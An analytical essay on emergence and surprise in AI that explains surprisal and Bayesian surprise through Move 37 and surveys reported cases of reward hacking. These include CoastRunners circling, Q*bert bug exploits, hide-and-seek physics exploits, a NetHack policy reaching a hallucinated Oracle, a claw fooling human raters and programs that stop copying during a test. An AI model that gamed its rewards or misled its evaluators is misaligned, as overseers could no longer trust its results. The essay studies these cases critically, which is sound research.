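Researchers in artificial life build simulated creatures and robots and watch what they do. They call a whole system's behaviour "emergent" when it seems to go beyond the rules its parts follow. In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère complained that their colleagues used the term too freely. A programmer looks for the bug when a bank's accounting program does something odd, but a researcher may label the odd behaviour of a simulated society emergent and never look for the cause.

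They proposed a test, published in full in 1999, with three conditions:

- **Design.** The designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its parts, in a language L1.
- **Observation.** An observer who fully knows the design describes the behaviour of the whole system over time, in a different language, L2.
- **Surprise.** The link between what the designer wrote in L1 and what the observer sees in L2 is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

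Because the observer has to know the design, the test doesn't count the surprise of people who have never seen the rules. One example is Langton's ant, a simulated ant that walks on a grid of black and white cells. If it lands on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left. If it lands on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. After thousands of moves, the ant starts to build a "highway", a repeating pattern that extends indefinitely in one direction. People who know both rules still don't see why the highway forms, so it passes the test. The ant learns nothing and has no reward, and its rules don't set a highway as a goal, so emergence in this sense is possible without agency.

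A wall-following robot fails Ronald and colleagues' test for emergence. Its designer gave it two behaviours, avoiding obstacles and seeking walls, which together make it travel alongside a wall. The roboticist Luc Steels had called this emergent because nothing in the robot senses or uses its distance from the wall. Ronald and colleagues disagree because anyone who knows about the two behaviours can easily work out the result. Simulated birds that flock by following three steering rules amazed people in 1987, but computer graphics has since made the technique so familiar that Ronald and colleagues doubt it still passes the test.

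People are easily surprised, so Ronald and colleagues put more weight on how long the surprise lasts. It fades once an observer can connect the rules to the behaviour, so it persists when that connection is still unclear after hard thought.

Two follow-up papers distinguish three grades of surprise. *Surprise versus unsurprise* (Ronald and Sipper, 2001) illustrates "unsurprise" with a cart that delivers office mail along a painted line. Its engineer understands the geometry and expects the cart to follow the plan exactly. The paper's example of "unsurprising surprise" is an imagined robot that learns to collect litter through simulated evolution and picks up 72% of it. The engineer expected the robot to work but cannot explain its strange path across the floor in terms of sensors and motors. Ronald and Sipper compare this to planning your own surprise party.

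"Surprising surprise" takes people completely aback. In *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, Ronald and Sipper say it is almost always nasty in engineering. They imagine a face scanner that recognises 98.5% of faces in the laboratory but 2.3% on its first day at city hall. The engineer works out that the lighting is different, which explains the failure in the language of observation, but still cannot explain it in terms of the connections in the scanner's network. The engineer can only retrain the network on site.

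Most surprises in reinforcement learning are probably middle-grade. Designers who train a policy on Breakout expect it to find some way of scoring. A tunnel through the wall may delight them, but it is the kind of thing they were hoping for.

Ronald and Sipper also apply the test to networks that sort patterns, such as handwritten letters, into classes. Even an observer who knows every connection in such a network cannot fully explain how it classifies patterns that were not in its training data, so the network passes. The image classifier AlexNet would pass for the same reason, so this test, like the Lovelace Test, does not separate agents from other systems.

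### Can a property depend on who is looking?

Stepney, Polack and Turner, in *Engineering Emergence*, object that a scientific property "cannot depend on the ignorance of an observer". Their example is the glider, a pattern that moves across the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. If emergence requires surprise, a glider is emergent only the first time someone sees one, and only if they hadn't already heard about it. Stepney and colleagues keep the requirement of two languages but drop the surprise. They suggest measuring the strength of emergence by how far apart the two languages are, perhaps by checking how much shorter a description becomes in the higher-level one.

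Ronald and colleagues had already accepted that whether behaviour counts as emergent depends on how sophisticated the observer is, and they had precedents for tying emergence to an observer. Peter Cariani, for example, had defined it as a system's deviation from an observer's model of it. On that definition, it isn't strange that the flocking birds stopped counting as emergent, because the observers' model of them had improved.

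The objection is more serious when people use surprise as evidence of agency, because a policy does not lose its goal once somebody understands it. Surprise can still be a legitimate quantity if researchers treat it as a relation between a behaviour and a named predictor. Ronald and colleagues came close to this approach when they remarked that anyone who accepts Cariani's definition would want to document their expectations before diagnosing emergence. They suggested that the first condition could then read "Design (Expectations)".

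### Surprisal and Bayesian surprise

Once the expectations are probabilities, the arithmetic is simple. If a model gave an event x the probability P(x) before it happened, then

surprisal(x) = −log₂ P(x)

Researchers measure surprisal in bits. An event that a model gives a probability of 1 has a surprisal of zero. A fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit, and ten heads in a row have a surprisal of 10 bits. The same event can have a surprisal of 10 bits under one model and almost none under another, so we can't interpret a surprisal figure without knowing which model's probabilities were used to calculate it.

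Surprisal measures only how improbable an event was. Bayesian surprise measures how much the event changed someone's mind. Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe it for a learning program that is unsure how its environment works. It is the divergence between the program's beliefs after an observation and its beliefs before. For a list of hypotheses h, this is

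Bayesian surprise = Σ P(h | x) × log₂ [P(h | x) / P(h)]

where P(h) is the probability of a hypothesis before the observer sees x, and P(h | x) is its probability afterwards.

The two measures can give different values for the same event, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose someone watching Breakout is 90% confident that the policy just returns the ball and 10% confident that it aims for the edge of the wall. The next five hits all land at the same edge, which has a probability of 0.001 if the policy just returns the ball and 0.5 if it aims. The overall probability of these hits is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0509, so the surprisal is 4.3 bits. The observer's confidence that the policy aims rises from 10% to 98%, and the Bayesian surprise is 3.1 bits.

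Now suppose the observer knows that the policy makes a random twitch once in every thousand moves, and then sees one. The surprisal is higher, at about 10 bits. But the observer learns nothing from the twitch, so the Bayesian surprise is zero.

Bayesian surprise is therefore closer to what an argument about agency needs, but it does not show whether an observation made agency more or less likely. If an observation raises the probability that a system is an agent from 50% to 75%, the Bayesian surprise is 0.19 bits, the same as if the probability falls from 50% to 25%. The result also depends on which hypotheses the observer considered beforehand. Designers who never imagined a tunnel never assigned it a probability, and neither formula handles that situation well. Ronald and Sipper's "surprising surprise" is often of this kind.

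### When the program's own predictions fail

Achiam and Sastry wanted to measure surprise for a practical reason that has nothing to do with designers. A program needs to find some reward before it can learn to get more. In games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, a program that explores by pressing random buttons may hardly ever find any. Achiam and Sastry therefore train a second network alongside the policy to predict what will happen next, and pay the policy a bonus whenever the prediction is poor:

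r′ = r − η log P(s′ | s, a)

Here r is the ordinary reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the second network gave to the new situation s′ after action a in situation s, and η sets the size of the bonus. With natural logarithms and η at 0.1, a result given a probability of 90% adds a bonus of about 0.01, and one given 1% adds about 0.46. The policy learns to reach situations that the second network predicts badly. As those predictions improve, the bonus shrinks and the policy shifts to other situations.

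In five simulated control tasks where reward was rare, the typical run without a bonus scored nothing, while runs with the surprisal bonus did well on all five. Achiam and Sastry also tried a bonus from a prediction network that never learned, to see whether any random bonus would work. This bonus was enough for the easiest task but failed on most of the others.

A known weakness of a surprisal bonus is that a policy could keep collecting it by watching events that stay unpredictable however much the program learns, such as static on a television. Achiam and Sastry propose an alternative bonus for improvement in the predictions, log P_new(s′ | s, a) − log P_old(s′ | s, a), which falls to zero once there is nothing more to learn. They note that it resembles Bayesian surprise.

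Researchers in this area sometimes write that a program is "surprised" or even "excited", but these words refer to a number in the training process. That number can be high when the designers' surprise is low. A designer who adds the bonus expects the policy to head for unfamiliar places, whatever the second network predicted. People can also be astonished by a move that the program's calculations favoured.

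### Move 37

The most famous such move came in March 2016, when AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind laboratory, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge of the board. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, says Go players learn from a young age to play this kind of move only on the third or fourth line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, includes his account.

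*The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016), a magazine report from the match, records how people reacted to the move. One commentator called it very strange, and another thought it was a mistake. Lee left the room for a while, then took nearly fifteen minutes to reply. Fan Hui, a three-time European champion who had spent five months playing against AlphaGo, said he had never seen a human play such a move, and called it beautiful. AlphaGo's builders were no better prepared, and Silver, who was one of them, had no more insight at that moment than anyone else watching.

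The researcher Marc Lanctot watched with colleagues in DeepMind's London office while Lucas Baker, who knew both Go and the technology behind AlphaGo, explained the moves. Lanctot recalled to Dharna and colleagues that one move took Baker aback and made him pause. The group then spent an hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be. Lanctot did not fully grasp how unexpected the move was until he saw the public's reaction, including T-shirts about it, so some of the surprise he now remembers seems to have come from other people.

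After the game, Silver went back to the control room and looked up AlphaGo's calculations. Part of the program was a network trained on expert games, which estimated how likely a human was to play each possible move. AlphaGo used these estimates to decide which moves to consider. For Move 37 the estimate was one in ten thousand, a figure that Google also gave in its own account of the match. The surprisal is therefore

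−log₂(1/10,000) = log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits

which makes the move slightly less likely than thirteen heads in a row. One in ten thousand is a round number and a network's estimate, not a count from real games. But a moderate error would make little difference, since doubling or halving the probability changes the surprisal by only one bit.

AlphaGo chose its moves by searching ahead through possible continuations and estimating who was winning, rather than by predicting what a human would do. It had learned to make these estimates from millions of games against versions of itself. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, points out that Move 37 must have scored very highly in this search to overcome its low probability as a human move. The search involved some random sampling, so even someone with the trained program might not have been certain of the move. They would still have thought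 it far more likely than one in ten thousand once the search had favoured it.

The table gives the surprisal of the same move for four predictors. The probabilities in the last two rows are invented for illustration.

| Predictor | Probability of Move 37 | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's estimate of human play | 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 bits |
| Someone who treats all 325 or so empty points on the board as equally likely | 1 in 325 | 8.3 bits |
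| A Go player who has studied AlphaGo's games | 1 in 20 | 4.3 bits |
| Someone watching AlphaGo's search just before it moves | 9 in 10 | 0.15 bits |

Someone who knew nothing about Go would have been less surprised than the experts, because the experts had learned to rule out the move. Their surprise is good evidence about how they understood the game.

Lee also played a brilliant and unlikely move, the 78th of the fourth game, which he went on to win. Google says that this move, too, had a one in 10,000 chance of being played, which is a surprisal of 13.3 bits, but people already regarded Lee as an agent without that figure. Random play would also produce high surprisal. A player who picked at random among 325 points would make moves with an average surprisal of at least 8.3 bits under any model of human play, and usually more, because human players concentrate on a few sensible points.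 In a text published by Google Arts & Culture, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis says that anyone can play an original move by playing randomly, so a creative move must also be effective.

Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had thought AlphaGo worked by calculating probabilities and was "merely a machine", but that the move changed his mind. The move did come from probability calculations. Lee had underestimated how far such calculations could depart from ordinary human play and still succeed. His change of mind was a large Bayesian surprise, but he treated evidence of the program's skill as evidence of what kind of thing it was.

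Silver offers a better reason to see the move as more than a lucky number. He says that AlphaGo discovered its value "through its own process of introspection and analysis". "Analysis" seems fair, because the program compared lines of play before choosing a move, much as a person solves a problem by imagining the steps. Butlin would count this towards acting for reasons, and it might reasonably be called a form of insight. "Introspection" is a stronger claim, because it normally means examining one's own thoughts, and AlphaGo examined positions on a board. One objection even to "insight" is that people can usually apply an insight to other kinds of problem, while AlphaGo could search only Go positions, under rules that its designers had supplied. The case on either side rests on how AlphaGo chose its moves, so it would be equally strong if the search had led to a dull move that every commentator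 predicted.

Move 37 has become less surprising since AlphaGo played it in 2016. A year after the match, DeepMind reported that players of all levels were trying new moves and re-examining inherited ideas. Silver says the fifth-line shoulder hit is now part of Go knowledge. Dharna and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Shin and others as evidence that human players have improved by breaking away from traditional strategies. If a network trained on today's games gave Move 37 a higher probability, the move's surprisal would be lower, even though AlphaGo's choice in 2016 would be the same.

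AlphaGo Zero, a later version of the program, also learned by playing against itself. Silver recalls that over 40 days of training it found the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of sequences nobody knew. The same process produced both kinds of sequence, and they differ only in whether people already knew them. Silver adds that nobody should be surprised when systems left to learn this way find things that humans do not know. Move 37 was therefore an unsurprising surprise, in Ronald and Sipper's sense, for the people who built AlphaGo, because they expected the program to find new moves but had no idea that this would be one of them.

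### Asking for predictions first

Nobody asked the commentators in Seoul to write down the likely moves beforehand, but Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) collected similar predictions for a much simpler game in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. They showed a policy playing a war game to 124 people who had never studied computer science or AI. At each of 14 decisions, the policy had to attack one of four quadrants of a map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its friends were damaged. Before seeing each attack, the participants looked at the map, predicted which object the policy would attack, and gave their reasons.

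Anderson and colleagues divided the participants into four groups. One saw only the game. Another also saw, after each prediction, maps of the features that had most influenced the policy. A third saw bars showing how much reward of each type the policy estimated for each action. The last group saw both the maps and the bars.

Accuracy varied widely and did not improve with practice. At four of the decisions, at least three-quarters of the people who saw only the game predicted correctly. At several others, every group did worse than random guessing, which means that people had wrong expectations rather than none. At one decision, 77% expected the policy to attack an enemy tank, because the tank was weak or because it threatened a friend, but the policy attacked an enemy fort elsewhere.

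Attributing the right goal sometimes made the policy predictable again. Most of the few people who predicted the attack on the fort had seen the reward bars, and one of them reasoned that destroying a fort would earn more points than destroying a tank. They had replaced a human commander's goal with the policy's actual one. But at another decision, where the policy attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, everyone who had seen the bars but not the maps got it wrong. Knowing that the policy's goal was to earn points wasn't enough, because they also needed to know how much weight it gave to its own health.

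Participants who saw both kinds of explanation described the policy's method significantly better than those who saw only the game. Yet at three decisions they made the worst predictions of any group, apparently because they tried to consider too much information. So someone can describe a policy well in general terms and still be surprised by its next move. The experiment used only one simplified game, and its participants were not designers, who might have done better.

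The policy also had a quirk that its designers had to investigate. It predicted heavy penalties for harming its friends, even when it was about to attack an enemy. Anderson and colleagues called this "paranoia" and traced it to the training method. During training, the policy sometimes picked targets at random and hit friends, and the method factored those accidents into the policy's predictions. The random choices stopped when training ended, but the pessimistic predictions remained. Only eight participants noticed the quirk, and all eight had seen the reward bars.

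In 2023 a research team led by TurnTrout collected predictions from people with considerable expertise before publishing its work on a network trained to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese had always been somewhere in the top-right corner. *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* asked readers what the network would do when the cheese was elsewhere. TurnTrout had also asked team members to record their own predictions throughout the project, so that they would notice when they really were surprised.

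In the questionnaire, readers described how the mouse would move and which features of a maze would matter. They then gave probabilities for statements about the network's internals, such as that it planned towards a single objective, had several goals that different situations activated, or was something weirder. TurnTrout promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive, and urged readers not to treat the announcement as a hint that the methods had worked.

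Two of the published replies show how differently the same result can surprise informed people. Both readers expected the mouse to go for the cheese when it was near and to head for the top right otherwise. They disagreed about whether researchers could easily steer the mouse to chosen places by editing the network's internal signals by hand. One gave a 75% probability that this was not possible, and the other, answering a slightly different wording, gave 7%. If such editing turned out to be possible, the surprisal would be 2 bits for the first reader and 0.1 for the second; if not, it would be 0.4 and 3.8 bits respectively.

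The exercise had weaknesses. One reader had already talked to the team about its results and warned that this might have affected the answers. Another declined to give a probability for some statements that began "We will conclude", because the team would decide whether they came true. Collecting predictions also does not protect researchers from misreading their own results. The team at first thought four features of a maze predicted whether the mouse would go for the cheese. In a later statistical analysis, Peli and Alex found strong evidence for two of them and weak evidence for a third, and concluded that the fourth was a statistical artefact.

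### Memory and selection

TurnTrout wanted predictions in writing because of hindsight bias. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to feel that they saw it coming, so they underreport their surprise. Lanctot's experience suggests that people can also overstate their surprise when they look back, since the public's excitement persuaded him that Move 37 was stranger than he had realised while watching it. Silver's account in *AI Finds A Way* comes from an interview four years after the match, and Lanctot wrote his for a collection that appeared ten years after it. Both men are good witnesses to what happened, but neither can now say how likely he would have thought the move just before AlphaGo played it.

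AlphaGo computed the one-in-ten-thousand probability during the game, before anybody knew how the move would turn out, so hindsight could not have affected it. But Silver looked it up only because the move had attracted so much attention. People had less reason to ask how probable AlphaGo's ordinary moves in the five games were. The same selection affects any collection of surprising behaviour. A reader of a hundred stories about policies that surprised their designers cannot tell whether they come from two hundred training runs or two million.

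Recorded predictions would help with both problems, but they seem to be uncommon. Dharna and colleagues say that researchers seldom formally document even the surprises, which mostly circulate as anecdotes and cautionary tales. Recording predictions would take little work. Before looking at a trained policy, its designers could list a few things it might do, give each a probability, and leave some probability for anything they had not thought of.

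## First-hand reports of surprising play

Designers rarely write down their predictions, so most of the evidence about surprising play consists of stories they told afterwards. Researchers have gathered many of these stories into three collections, which use different criteria for inclusion.

### The collections

Joel Lehman and colleagues compiled *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018; journal version 2020). In digital evolution, a computer makes random variants of a program or a simulated creature, keeps those with the best scores, and varies them again. Stories of surprising results seldom fit into an ordinary scientific paper, so the compilers asked researchers for first-hand accounts and checked the facts. In one account, the computer scientist Karl Sims scored simulated creatures on how fast their centre of mass moved horizontally, expecting them to evolve some way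 of walking, but they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over.

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, maintains a list called *Specification gaming examples in AI*. She defines specification gaming, also called reward hacking, as finding a solution that literally satisfies the stated objective but doesn't solve the problem the designer had in mind. She merged several older lists and takes new entries through an online form. She includes only clear hacks, so a policy that just plays badly does not qualify, however surprising it is.

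*AI Finds A Way*, which contains the accounts of Move 37, is the most recent collection. Dharna and colleagues publicly asked for stories in which AI "acted in a way that surprised its creators", especially if the behaviour could seem unsafe. They also approached people who had told them such stories before, for instance over drinks at a conference. They collected 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers. They count 16 as newly documented, though these include a NetHack case that Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) had already published in *Motif*. The other ten came from interviews, papers and blog posts. They mostly left out staged tests of whether a model will deceive or threaten people, because they wanted behaviour that turned up during research on something else.

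The three collections are not independent, because Lehman and Krakovna also co-wrote *AI Finds A Way*. A case that appears in more than one collection counts as one observation.

The cases differ in what the designers failed to foresee. Some policies achieved the designers' goal in an unexpected way. Others earned a high score that turned out to be a poor measure of that goal, or relied on a fault in the software. Dharna and colleagues separate flawed rewards from flawed environments but point out that the boundary is fuzzy, because the reward and the environment together define the task.

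### New routes to the intended goal

In their 2015 paper on DQN, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described how the program learned to play Breakout by first digging a tunnel around the side of the wall and then sending the ball through it to the back, where it destroyed many bricks. They called this the optimal strategy and used it to illustrate that DQN could discover relatively long-term strategies. It works because a ball trapped above the wall keeps breaking bricks while the paddle has no chance to miss it. Human players already knew the trick, so the result was impressive because a program had found it from the screen and the score alone.

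In poker, the surprise was the size of the bets. People usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot. Libratus, a program that beat leading professionals in 2017, sometimes bet around $10,000 when the pot held only $100 or $200. Noam Brown, who led the team behind it, told an interviewer that good players had long avoided such "overbets" because they associated them with bad players. Each evening, his team gave the professionals a log of every hand Libratus had held that day, including those an opponent would normally never see, but the professionals still lost. Overbets have since become much more common in high-stakes poker.

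Diplodocus, a program Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy without conversation, played Germany as a naval power early in the game. Germany traditionally relies on armies, and fleets leave its border with France weak. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, told Dharna and colleagues that most French players could have attacked but didn't, because they saw no threat in a German fleet. He has adopted some of the program's ideas. He suspects the full opening would improve his average results, but he still won't play it because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in.

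Zijlstra's reluctance helps to explain the surprise. Training rewarded Diplodocus for its average result, whereas experienced people also try to avoid disasters. An observer who assumed that the program wanted to win safely would have misread the opening. Assuming that it was maximising its average result would have made the risk easier to understand, but neither assumption would have led the observer to expect a fleet.

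### High scores that nobody wanted

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case of reward hacking in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, so it included the game in an internal test of racing ability. The trained policy instead steered the boat into an isolated lagoon and drove in circles, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the policy scored on average 20% higher than human players.

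Dharna and colleagues describe CoastRunners as an Atari game from the Arcade Learning Environment, which appears to be a mistake. In its post, OpenAI doesn't mention Atari and says the experiments used Universe, its software for training programs on many kinds of games. OpenAI's instructions for Universe show Universe running a different racing game in a web browser. The error doesn't affect the lesson about rewards, but CoastRunners should not count as evidence about Atari policies.

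An example with invented figures shows how circling can outscore racing. Suppose the course has 60 targets worth 10 points each, so a perfect race earns 600 points and then ends. A circle in the lagoon takes ten seconds and earns 30 points. After 20 circles, or 200 seconds, the boat has matched the perfect race, and every further circle puts it ahead. Whether circling beats racing therefore depends on how quickly the targets return and how long the game lasts, and the rule "10 points per target" states neither.

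DeepMind (2020) explains the case as a failure of reward shaping, the practice of giving small rewards on the way to a goal because the goal itself is too rare to learn from. Shaping can change which policy is best unless the extra reward has a particular form, called potential-based:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ is a number the designers assign to each situation. Suppose Φ is the boat's distance along the course and the discount γ is 1. The boat then earns a bonus for each metre forwards and loses the same amount for each metre back. A full circle earns no net bonus, because the boat ends where it started. The targets in CoastRunners had no such penalty for going back.

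StarCraft II, a war game, produced a similar result. Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues trained teams of policies, each controlling one unit in a small battle, and rewarded them for damaging the enemy's health or shields. They expected the teams to learn to destroy the enemy quickly. But some enemy units have shields that grow back, and the policies learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again.

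In both games, the policies' behaviour would have baffled anyone who assumed that they wanted to win, but it makes sense if we assume that they wanted reward. Attributing the right goal makes the behaviour much more predictable, but so does knowing that training strengthens whatever earns reward.

### Faults in the software

In the Atari game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colour and avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used an evolution strategy, a simple form of digital evolution, to train networks to play it. Their program made 798 altered copies of a network by adding random noise to its roughly 1.7 million parameters. Each copy played one game. The program then combined the changes from the 50 best copies, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and repeated the process.

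Two of the resulting behaviours became well known. In one, the policy lured an enemy into following it off the edge of the pyramid. The policy lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points to regain it, so the policy could do this repeatedly. The game's rules allowed this, though its makers are unlikely to have intended it. The other behaviour relied on a bug. After finishing the first level, the policy hopped about seemingly at random until the cubes began to flash and the score rose sharply, for reasons Chrabaszcz and his colleagues did not know.

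They ran the longer version of their training three times and tested each final policy in 30 games. The average scores were 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137, which suggests that only one run found a way to exploit the bug on a large scale. That policy's scores still varied widely, with a standard deviation of 433,050, well above their average. If we treat each of its 30 games as ending in either a very high score or a score near zero, the average and standard deviation imply about eight high scores of just under a million points each.

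The games differed mainly in the random delay, of up to 30 steps, before the policy's first move. A policy that reliably pursued the jackpot should have handled such a small change. This one seems to have learned a sequence of moves that triggered the bug from only some starting points. This behaviour is weaker evidence of goal-directedness than the record score suggests.

The hide-and-seek experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, published in 2020, produced both useful inventions and faults. Two teams of policies played in a simulated space with movable boxes, ramps and walls, and the designers hoped competition would lead the teams to use these objects in clever ways. The first version of the space had no boundary, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever, and they always won. Dharna and colleagues report that the designers added outer walls and a penalty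 for leaving the area.

After that, the hiders learned to block doorways with boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over walls with ramps, as the designers had wanted. But the seekers also learned to climb onto a box and "surf" on it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulation let a player push itself along whether or not it was touching the ground. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that forced it through the wall, where the seekers could not reach it. Blocking a doorway and removing a ramp through a wall earned the same reward, so only the designers' idea of fair play distinguished them.

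In another example, from StarCraft, Samvelyan's team trained policies without the reward for damage. Rewards rose, and the researcher Jakob Foerster recalls thinking that training was going to plan. When the team watched the battles, they saw that the policies had learned to move their units out of the area where they could control them. StarCraft's built-in program then took over and fought quite competently. The team had expected rising rewards to mean better fighting, and they fixed the problem by changing how the software handled the boundary.

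The table lists six more cases from *AI Finds A Way*. Two depend on features of both the reward and the environment, so their classification is debatable.

| System | What the designers expected | What happened | What explains it | Kind of surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated humanoid | Some share of time with the feet on the ground, since zero seemed impossible | It dropped down and slid along on its hips | The designers had removed the rule that ended a trial when it fell | New route |
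| Programs in a 2021 NetHack contest | A rising score would mean progress through the dungeon | Many stayed on the early levels and killed monsters | Kills earned points, and finishing the game was too rare to learn from | Unwanted score |
| Policy for Pokémon Red | A reward for new screens would encourage travel | It stayed near moving water and flowers in the first town | Each animation counted as a new screen | Unwanted score |
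| Robot claw, judged by people on video | It would learn to grasp objects | It held the claw between the camera and the object | From one camera angle, this looked like grasping | Unwanted score |
| Policy for Minecraft | It would craft tools and then use them | It collected rewards for items that it had not made | A glitch made items appear in the inventory, and the reward counted them | Fault and unwanted score |
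| Policy trained in a learned imitation of Doom | It would learn to dodge fireballs | It moved in ways that stopped monsters from firing | The imitation was wrong about situations missing from its training data | Software fault |

### Surprising results without a player

Evolutionary searches have produced equally surprising results outside games. In an experiment reported in 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. A computer set the switches on a circuit board and measured the result. They left out capacitors, the parts that normally set an oscillator's rhythm, so that the search would have to find an unusual design. Circuits scored points for producing any signal at all, for coming close to 25,000 cycles per second, and for keeping a steady rhythm.

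One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency jumping about. Dharna and colleagues recount that Bird and Layzell discovered the circuit was a radio. The metal tracks on the board acted as an antenna, and the circuit amplified signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The scoring program sampled the output for only two milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and a radio signal could look steady over such a short time.

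This story has everything that makes the game cases striking. The designers set a goal, and the search met it in a way they had never imagined, using something outside the intended task, much as the StarCraft policies used the built-in program. Yet few people would call the radio an agent. It amplifies whatever arrives, and its output does not affect what it receives next.

Like the Q*bert policy, the radio came from making random changes and keeping what scored well. If the Q*bert policy has a better claim to agency, it must be because it responds to a changing screen with moves that affect its later inputs. Even then, it is a borderline case on Butlin's account, which requires a learning process that uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, because the evolution strategy used only each copy's final score.

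Reports of surprising behaviour can easily attribute intentions to software, as one evolution experiment shows. Claus Wilke and colleagues studied small computer programs that copied themselves and mutated. To stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, the researchers tested each mutant in isolation and discarded it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves whenever they received the inputs used in the test. Dharna and colleagues describe this as playing dead and attribute an "understanding of the test" to the programs. But the test would have produced the same result without any understanding, because it removed fast mutants that kept copying during the test and spared those that happened to stop.

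In another case, the designer had predicted a specific limit. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual optics experiments from standard laboratory parts, at first at random, and reused arrangements that worked. He was looking for complex forms of entanglement, a quantum link between particles, and believed that the parts he had allowed could produce at most nine dimensions of it. A week later the program had found ten, using an arrangement that left it undetermined which of two crystals had produced the photons. Krenn then learned that physicists had used a similar technique in the early 1990s. He had been as sure of his prediction as any game designer, and he was wrong because of a gap in his knowledge of physics.

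### Did a NetHack policy feign success?

*AI Finds A Way* summarises one of its cases as a program seeking out drug-induced hallucinations "to feign success in video games". The game is NetHack, a dungeon adventure from 1987 that draws its characters as letters and symbols. The task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down, and the software gave a reward of 50 for reaching her. Programs that learned from this reward alone made no progress because they never came across her.

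Klissarov and colleagues added a second reward based on a language model's general knowledge. Their method, Motif, works in three steps:

1. The language model Llama 2 compares pairs of short messages from the game, such as "The door opens.", and picks the one that suggests better play, or neither.
2. A second network learns to give each message a number, so that messages the language model preferred get higher numbers.
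3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on a weighted sum of this number and the reward from the task.

The message reward shrinks each time the same message reappears in a game, which discourages the policy from repeating one event. Policies trained on both rewards reached the Oracle in about 30% of games, according to Klissarov and colleagues, though the later collection gives 40%. No earlier method had made real progress on the task without copying human experts. But when the researchers looked at how the policy played, they saw that it almost never left the first level.

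Instead, the character survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mould, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed and ate the mould. In NetHack, a hallucinating character sees monsters as other creatures. The policy then brought the character close to another monster without attacking it, even if the monster attacked first. If the character lived long enough, the monster came to look like the Oracle. The software checked only whether a nearby character looked like her, so it marked the task complete.

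To feign success, a policy would have to represent the difference between the real Oracle and a false one, and act so that somebody mistook the false one for the real one. The training didn't require this. The policy received the same 50 points for a hallucinated Oracle as for a real one, so training strengthened the moves that led to either. Klissarov and colleagues' own phrase, that the policy learned "to dream of the goal state", has a similar problem, because it assumes that the policy had the designers' goal.

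The case still shows more than a simple reflex. The policy usually had to survive for thousands of turns before it could eat the mould, long before any reward for the Oracle. Once the character was hallucinating, the policy also stopped attacking monsters it would normally have fought, so it responded to the hallucination in some way, perhaps through the word "Hallu" at the bottom of the screen. This is good evidence that training made the policy sensitive to steps that lead to reward only later, which is relevant to Butlin's minimal agency. It is not evidence of pretence, since a policy could respond to the hallucination without representing the Oracle as false.

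Two comparisons also count against the idea that the system had a settled inclination to cheat. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the instructions to the language model without changing their meaning much, the resulting policy learned to go down through the dungeon and find the Oracle. In another version of the task, success counted only if the character was not hallucinating, and Motif still did well, though it succeeded less often. Which behaviour emerged depended on training details that nobody would call a motive.

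The robot claw in the table raises the same question. OpenAI wrote that such a policy could "trick the evaluators", and the evaluators were mistaken about what they saw. But the policy earned reward when people preferred a video clip, whatever their reason. After the team added visual cues that made depth easier to judge, the misleading position no longer worked. A policy can cause a false belief without aiming to, and we cannot tell from the video alone whether this one aimed to.

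### What the stories leave out

A single well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen. The boat in CoastRunners shows that a policy trained on a game's score will not always play the game as people understand it, and this would remain true however many other boats played as expected. The collections are strong evidence of what can happen, particularly when the researchers published videos or code.

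They cannot show how often such behaviour occurs. Dharna and colleagues write that creativity and even mischief are "the rule and not the exception", but they had asked people to send in surprising stories. The number of stories that reach a collection is roughly

training runs × share that surprise someone × share of surprises that people report

Twenty-six stories could therefore come from 2,600 runs (10% surprising, 10% of those reported) or from 2.6 million (0.1% surprising, 1% of those reported). Publicity also changes the share of surprises that people report. Krakovna's list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, received new submissions after it attracted attention, although nothing suggests that policies had started to misbehave more.

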